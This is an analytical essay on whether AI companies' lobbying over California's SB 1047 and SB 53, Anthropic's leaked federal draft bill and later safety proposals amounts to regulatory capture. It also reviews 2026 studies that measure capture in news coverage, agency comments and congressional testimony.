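Anthropic predicted in the letter that AI could enable serious misuse in biology and computer security within one to three years. By late 2026, AI had become very capable in at least computer security. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, though the attack needs impractical amounts of computing power. This makes the danger Wiener had in mind harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that the plans and audits in SB 1047 would have reduced that danger.

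The veto also did less lasting damage, if any, than its critics might have feared. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois all had laws on the most powerful models, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Illinois even requires outside audits. For someone who supported the bill, the veto's harm to the public is therefore some lost time and the provisions that later laws left out.

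Whether the lobbying against SB 1047 was regulatory capture depends on the merits of the bill. People who think it would have made a catastrophe less likely can reasonably suspect capture that kept regulation too weak. But if the bill would have slowed research without improving safety, the lobbying served the public, even if it was decisive.

The result would have been just as disputed if Newsom had signed the bill. Industry influence would have been easier to show, because Anthropic asked for specific changes and Wiener made some of them. People who preferred the original bill could have called the amended law weak-rule capture, while those who thought it would hurt open models could have called it entry-barrier capture.

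### SB 53 and the money behind both camps

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. The following month David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging startups.

Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to harm them. The exemption is a good answer for SB 53, because a duty that does not apply to a startup cannot drive it out of business. It is a weaker answer to the worry that 50 states will each pass a different law, some without such an exemption.

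Sacks was at least right that Anthropic was working hard on state laws, and it went on to do more. According to 凤凰网, Amodei wrote in his December 2026 post that after SB 53 passed, the company pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He also believed that it had played a key part in passing the Illinois law. These statements are clear evidence of Anthropic's influence, but they don't show whether the laws harm the public or shut anyone out of the market.

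OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, joined Anthropic in endorsing the Illinois bill before the legislature passed it in May 2026, according to Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. An advocate of the entry-barrier theory could point out that OpenAI became friendlier to regulation as it acquired a larger business to defend. But the risks had also become more obvious, and a company that expects some kind of law has reason to support a version it finds acceptable.

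People in the AI industry were also spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged by backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It opposes candidates who favor strict state regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

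Each side could call the other's spending an attempt at capture. One think tank leader had warned Wei against treating the industry as "monolithic," and that warning has proved right. When companies and investors pay to promote opposite policies, we can learn little from total industry spending about which policy the industry has bought.

### A draft bill with two sets of critics

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates, many of whom had been on Anthropic's side over SB 1047, were the first to complain.

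Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, described the terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the result.

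Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July with bipartisan support. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker and might make it legally harder than it already was to stop the release of a dangerous model. One problem was that evaluators would need no license. If developers could choose their own evaluators, one that failed many models would soon run out of customers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

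The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation. Illinois had enacted an audit requirement three months earlier, with Anthropic's endorsement. Wei and colleagues listed replacing state rules with a poor federal one as a harmful outcome, so this part of the draft fits weak-rule capture quite closely.

Anthropic told lawmakers that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the draft put ideas the company had advocated for months into legislative language for a few congressional offices, and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He objected that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it is asking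 for, and that lawmakers may treat a weak opening request as the starting point for a compromise.

Amodei took responsibility in his December post. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone further than it should have, and that he had not read the document himself. He cited this last point as evidence that the draft was never a serious attempt to pass a law, writing that he would otherwise have read every word twice, as he had with SB 1047.

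The admission led critics to accuse Anthropic of wanting too much regulation, within a few days of others accusing it of wanting too little. 凤凰网 reported that some social media users asked why the head of a private company was designing American law at all. One accused Amodei of seeking control over who may develop AI, and others thought he wanted to suppress open models that threatened Anthropic's business. Bullock, whose criticism had prompted the post, had instead been asking Anthropic to match its words on safety with its actions.

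Both accusations can be true, because a law could be too weak to stop a dangerous model and still require enough paperwork to burden a small competitor. But the evidence for the first is stronger. Hashim and Bullock could point to particular clauses in the draft, while the critics who suspected a plot against open models relied mostly on Anthropic's apparent motive. Neither group can yet call the draft a case of capture in the paper's sense, because Congress has not enacted it.

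### Amodei's plan of November 2026

Between the leak and the post, Amodei had asked for far stricter rules. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators working inside the companies, and would limit the speed of AI development. One limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen wrote that the government could also block training or releases. Amodei opposed a general pause because he thought it would be infeasible and would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

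Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture." In the post that VandeHei and Allen quoted, he argued that the requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb," especially labs that sell a single family of models. A business that builds many small custom models would have to pay such costs repeatedly. In September he had recommended using product liability to discipline AI companies, without any system of government approval, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability was also one of the main tools in SB 1047.

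There were other reasons to suspect Anthropic's motives. After Amodei's first essay on slowing down, Karpf observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public. A rule that slows everyone equally could help the leader stay ahead. But the waiting period might instead help competitors catch up, because it would stop the company with the best new model from immediately using it to build a better one.

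Amodei had anticipated the accusation in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when this got it accused of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture." The company had also taken some steps that cost it money, including a six-week delay in training its next model. The delay is some evidence of sincerity, but a company might also accept one that long to get a favorable law.

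More companies were asking for limits than in 2024. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global agreement to keep humans in control. According to the theory of entry-barrier capture, leading companies would ask for regulation together, which they had not done over SB 1047. But no federal law had followed by early December, so Sacks's accusation was still a prediction, as Andreessen's had been in 2023.

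The quality of the forecast depends largely on which models a law would cover. SB 1047 and SB 53 both exempted small developers, and a similar federal law would exempt most of the custom models that Sacks was worried about. However, VandeHei and Allen noted that safety advocates also see risks in smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify. Covering those models would answer Newsom's 2024 objection, but it would also make Sacks's argument about fixed costs much stronger.

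## How researchers have used and tested the paper

Two studies from 2026 that tried to observe regulatory capture cite the 2024 paper. One counted signs of capture in news articles, and the other examined the evidence that companies and others send to federal agencies. Both use the paper mostly as background, and neither repeats its interviews.

A law blog reproduced the paper's summary in *Regulatory Capture* (2024) on September 25, before Wei and colleagues published the conference version on October 16. Web searches for the paper's title turn up no press coverage.

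The four authors gave their RAND brief of December 13 a milder title, "Managing Industry Influence in U.S. AI Policy." The text, part of which Longterm Wiki copied, is also careful about capture, saying only that industry influence "could cause" it. The brief is less careful in reporting the interviews, saying that companies try to influence policy "primarily" through agenda-setting, advocacy, academia and information management. Those four channels came up in the most interviews, but that doesn't show that companies rely on them most.

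### Counting capture in the news

In May 2026, Birhane and colleagues published a longer list of ways AI companies can capture regulation. Seven experts had met weekly for about 10 months to discuss news reports, and the team also drew on research about the tobacco, oil and drug industries. Their list has 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate.

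Much of Birhane and colleagues' list overlaps with the 15 mechanisms in the 2024 paper, such as lobbying, the revolving door and industry money for research. They cite that paper in one sentence of their literature review, crediting it and the study by Gorwa and colleagues with identifying several mechanisms. They justify their own list by saying that a clear and complete one was lacking, but they do not compare it with the one in the 2024 paper.

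The newer list's main addition is evasion of the law, which covers companies that ignore existing laws, interpret them too generously, or move work to places with weaker ones. Under the definition that Wei and colleagues use, this would not normally be capture, because a company that breaks a privacy law has not changed the law. But lawbreaking can become a way of changing policy. An economist told Wei that AI companies might follow "the kind of Uber model," in which a company disrupts the taxi commissions until they have to legalize it. The newer list has no entries for status, group identity or personal relationships, which made up the 2024 paper's category of cultural capture.

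The team then looked for the 27 mechanisms in 100 news articles, 25 of which researchers had shared on a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports. Two team members read each article separately. At first they marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles. In another 44 they agreed on at least one, and in the remaining 35 they had none in common. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label that either of them still thought had insufficient evidence, which left 249 instances.

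The low rate of initial agreement suggests that even people who share a set of definitions find it hard to recognize capture in a news report, though some of the differences were oversights and the final labels could still be correct. The coders of the 2024 interviews agreed far more often, probably because the experts were responding to a table of named mechanisms, so many of their answers would have named a mechanism.

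The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles, and the revolving door appeared in 24 and 5 percent, respectively. The researchers had collected the forum articles because they were about regulation and capture, so the Reuters sample is a better guide to ordinary news coverage. It is still a poor guide to how much lobbying took place, since most private meetings are never reported.

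Birhane and colleagues also sorted the arguments that people in the articles used to justify capture into 11 kinds. They include the claims that a country will fall behind its rivals and that lawmakers do not understand the technology. All 11 favor lighter regulation or less government, which fits what most of the 2024 paper's interviewees feared.

However, the study was not well designed to detect companies exaggerating risks, because its list of mechanisms includes only playing them down. A coder who read about Altman asking the Senate for licensing rules might have chosen "ethics washing" as the closest label, which means posing as a guardian of ethics or safety without meaningful action. That label would have missed Andreessen's point that executives really wanted the rules.

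Birhane and colleagues conclude that policymakers should treat corporate capture "as an emergency." Wei and colleagues had warned that declaring policy captured during an ongoing debate can be premature, confusing or counterproductive. Timing may explain part of the difference. By 2026 the European Commission had proposed simplifying the AI Act before it was fully in force, and President Trump had signed an order meant to stop states from regulating AI. Critics of industry influence could by then point to specific decisions, which the experts interviewed in early 2024 mostly could not do.

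The 249 instances do little to support the call for an emergency, though. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether the mechanisms affected any regulation.

### Evidence in public comments

According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that AI is especially susceptible to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. These conditions would help a company that wants weak rules as much as one that wants to keep out rivals, so they don't support one of the 2023 accusations over the other.

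The gap in knowledge is the easiest of the three to study, because US agencies publish much of what companies tell them. When an agency proposes a rule, anyone can submit comments, and the agency must consider them before finalizing the rule. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in 2010 that well-funded participants can gain an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical information. She called this "information capture." Wei and colleagues use that term for a broader category and call Wagner's mechanism information overload.

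Only one of the 2024 interviewees, a technology policy analyst, brought up information overload. The analyst noted that many companies and industry groups had submitted comments on the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Wei and colleagues thought this could be a limited example of information overload.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 40 federal dockets, the public files in which agencies collect comments on a proposed rule or a request for information. They started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing those shorter than two pages, near-identical letters from mass campaigns and some other files. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared different kinds of commenters, adjusting for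 comment length.

Businesses supplied less evidence than most other organizations. In texts of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and government bodies about twice as many. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. Businesses relied mostly on websites, while universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

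Tran and colleagues also found that businesses did not cite their own work more than other commenters did. They had expected a difference like the one an earlier study of the food industry had found. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations, and these 38 included more civil society groups than businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments "alone" are a means to information capture.

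This is useful evidence against the simple view that companies overwhelm regulators with studies. But Wagner was worried about the volume of information, and adjusting for comment length removes much of the difference in volume. A very long comment with few citations can still take up much of an agency's time. Tran and colleagues also left out attached reports and other documents, and attaching these could be a good way to overload a regulator. Businesses also submitted more comments than any other group, with 709.

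Trade associations cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses did, and more than three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies may rely on informal sources in their own comments and leave the legal arguments to their associations. Two of Wei's interviewees thought that the largest companies may have more control over what these associations do. If companies do act through their associations, the figures for businesses alone understate how much evidence the industry supplies.

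Any study of comments covers only one channel of influence. A company that can talk to officials privately has less need to persuade them in public comments. Tran and colleagues similarly note that industry has an enormous advantage in the media, lobbying and congressional testimony. They could not test whether the comments changed any rules, because many of the dockets had not yet led to regulation. They also did not record which policies the commenters wanted, so their results cannot show whether companies were asking for weaker rules or for barriers against competitors.

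The study's title comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke, who distinguished "honest brokers," who widen the choices open to policymakers, from "issue advocates," who narrow them. Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as honest brokers because they cited many kinds of evidence, and businesses as issue advocates. This classification is the least convincing part of the study because an advocacy group can cite laws, research and news reports that all support the same policy. The authors acknowledge that they did not examine what each citation was for.

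They cite the 2024 paper three times. The first two citations support general statements that AI regulation is vulnerable to capture and that regulators depend on companies' expertise. In the third, they credit Wei and colleagues with showing why researchers should also study the demand side of regulation. That would mean asking how officials find and use evidence, as well as who offers it to them. The 2024 paper's proposal to hire more technical staff is aimed at the same problem.

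### Safety talk and weak rules

Congressional testimony is another public record of what companies tell policymakers. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The first was the one where Altman asked for licenses. Leach writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. In her account, their stories about the past and future of AI made some kinds of regulation seem natural and others infeasible or even anti-American.

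This is a form of agenda-setting. But Leach's judgment of the testimony depends partly on her view of the technology. She thinks companies exaggerate what AI can do, and that models copy their training material without learning or understanding. People who share this view will tend to hear a warning about very powerful AI as marketing, while people who think such systems are possible may hear it as a public service.

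Leach also draws on an earlier example from legal scholar Ari Waldman's work on privacy. In more than 15 hearings before the Senate Commerce Committee between 2015 and 2020, technology executives described privacy as a matter of users' choice and control over what they disclose. Companies could honestly support privacy in this narrow sense while still collecting huge amounts of data.

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge make a related argument about safety in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025). As Tran and colleagues summarize it, technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight toward voluntary standards that favor AI companies. For example, a company could publish its own safety plan and test results, then tell lawmakers that a binding law would add little.

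One of the 2024 interviewees had noticed something similar, telling Wei that companies selectively share examples of responsible behavior, partly to suggest that the government has less need to intervene. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private.

In the 2023 dispute, LeCun and Andreessen expected talk of danger to produce strict rules. If Yew and Judge are right, the same talk can also produce weak ones, so Altman's warnings about AI are poor evidence of what kind of law OpenAI wanted, and the company's opposition to SB 1047 is better evidence. But Anthropic, which also had a voluntary safety plan, cautiously supported the amended bill, so companies that adopt voluntary standards do not necessarily use them to resist a law.

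Voluntary standards can also make binding rules easier to write. Several large developers had already adopted safety frameworks on their own before SB 53 required them to publish one, and they can no longer legally stop.
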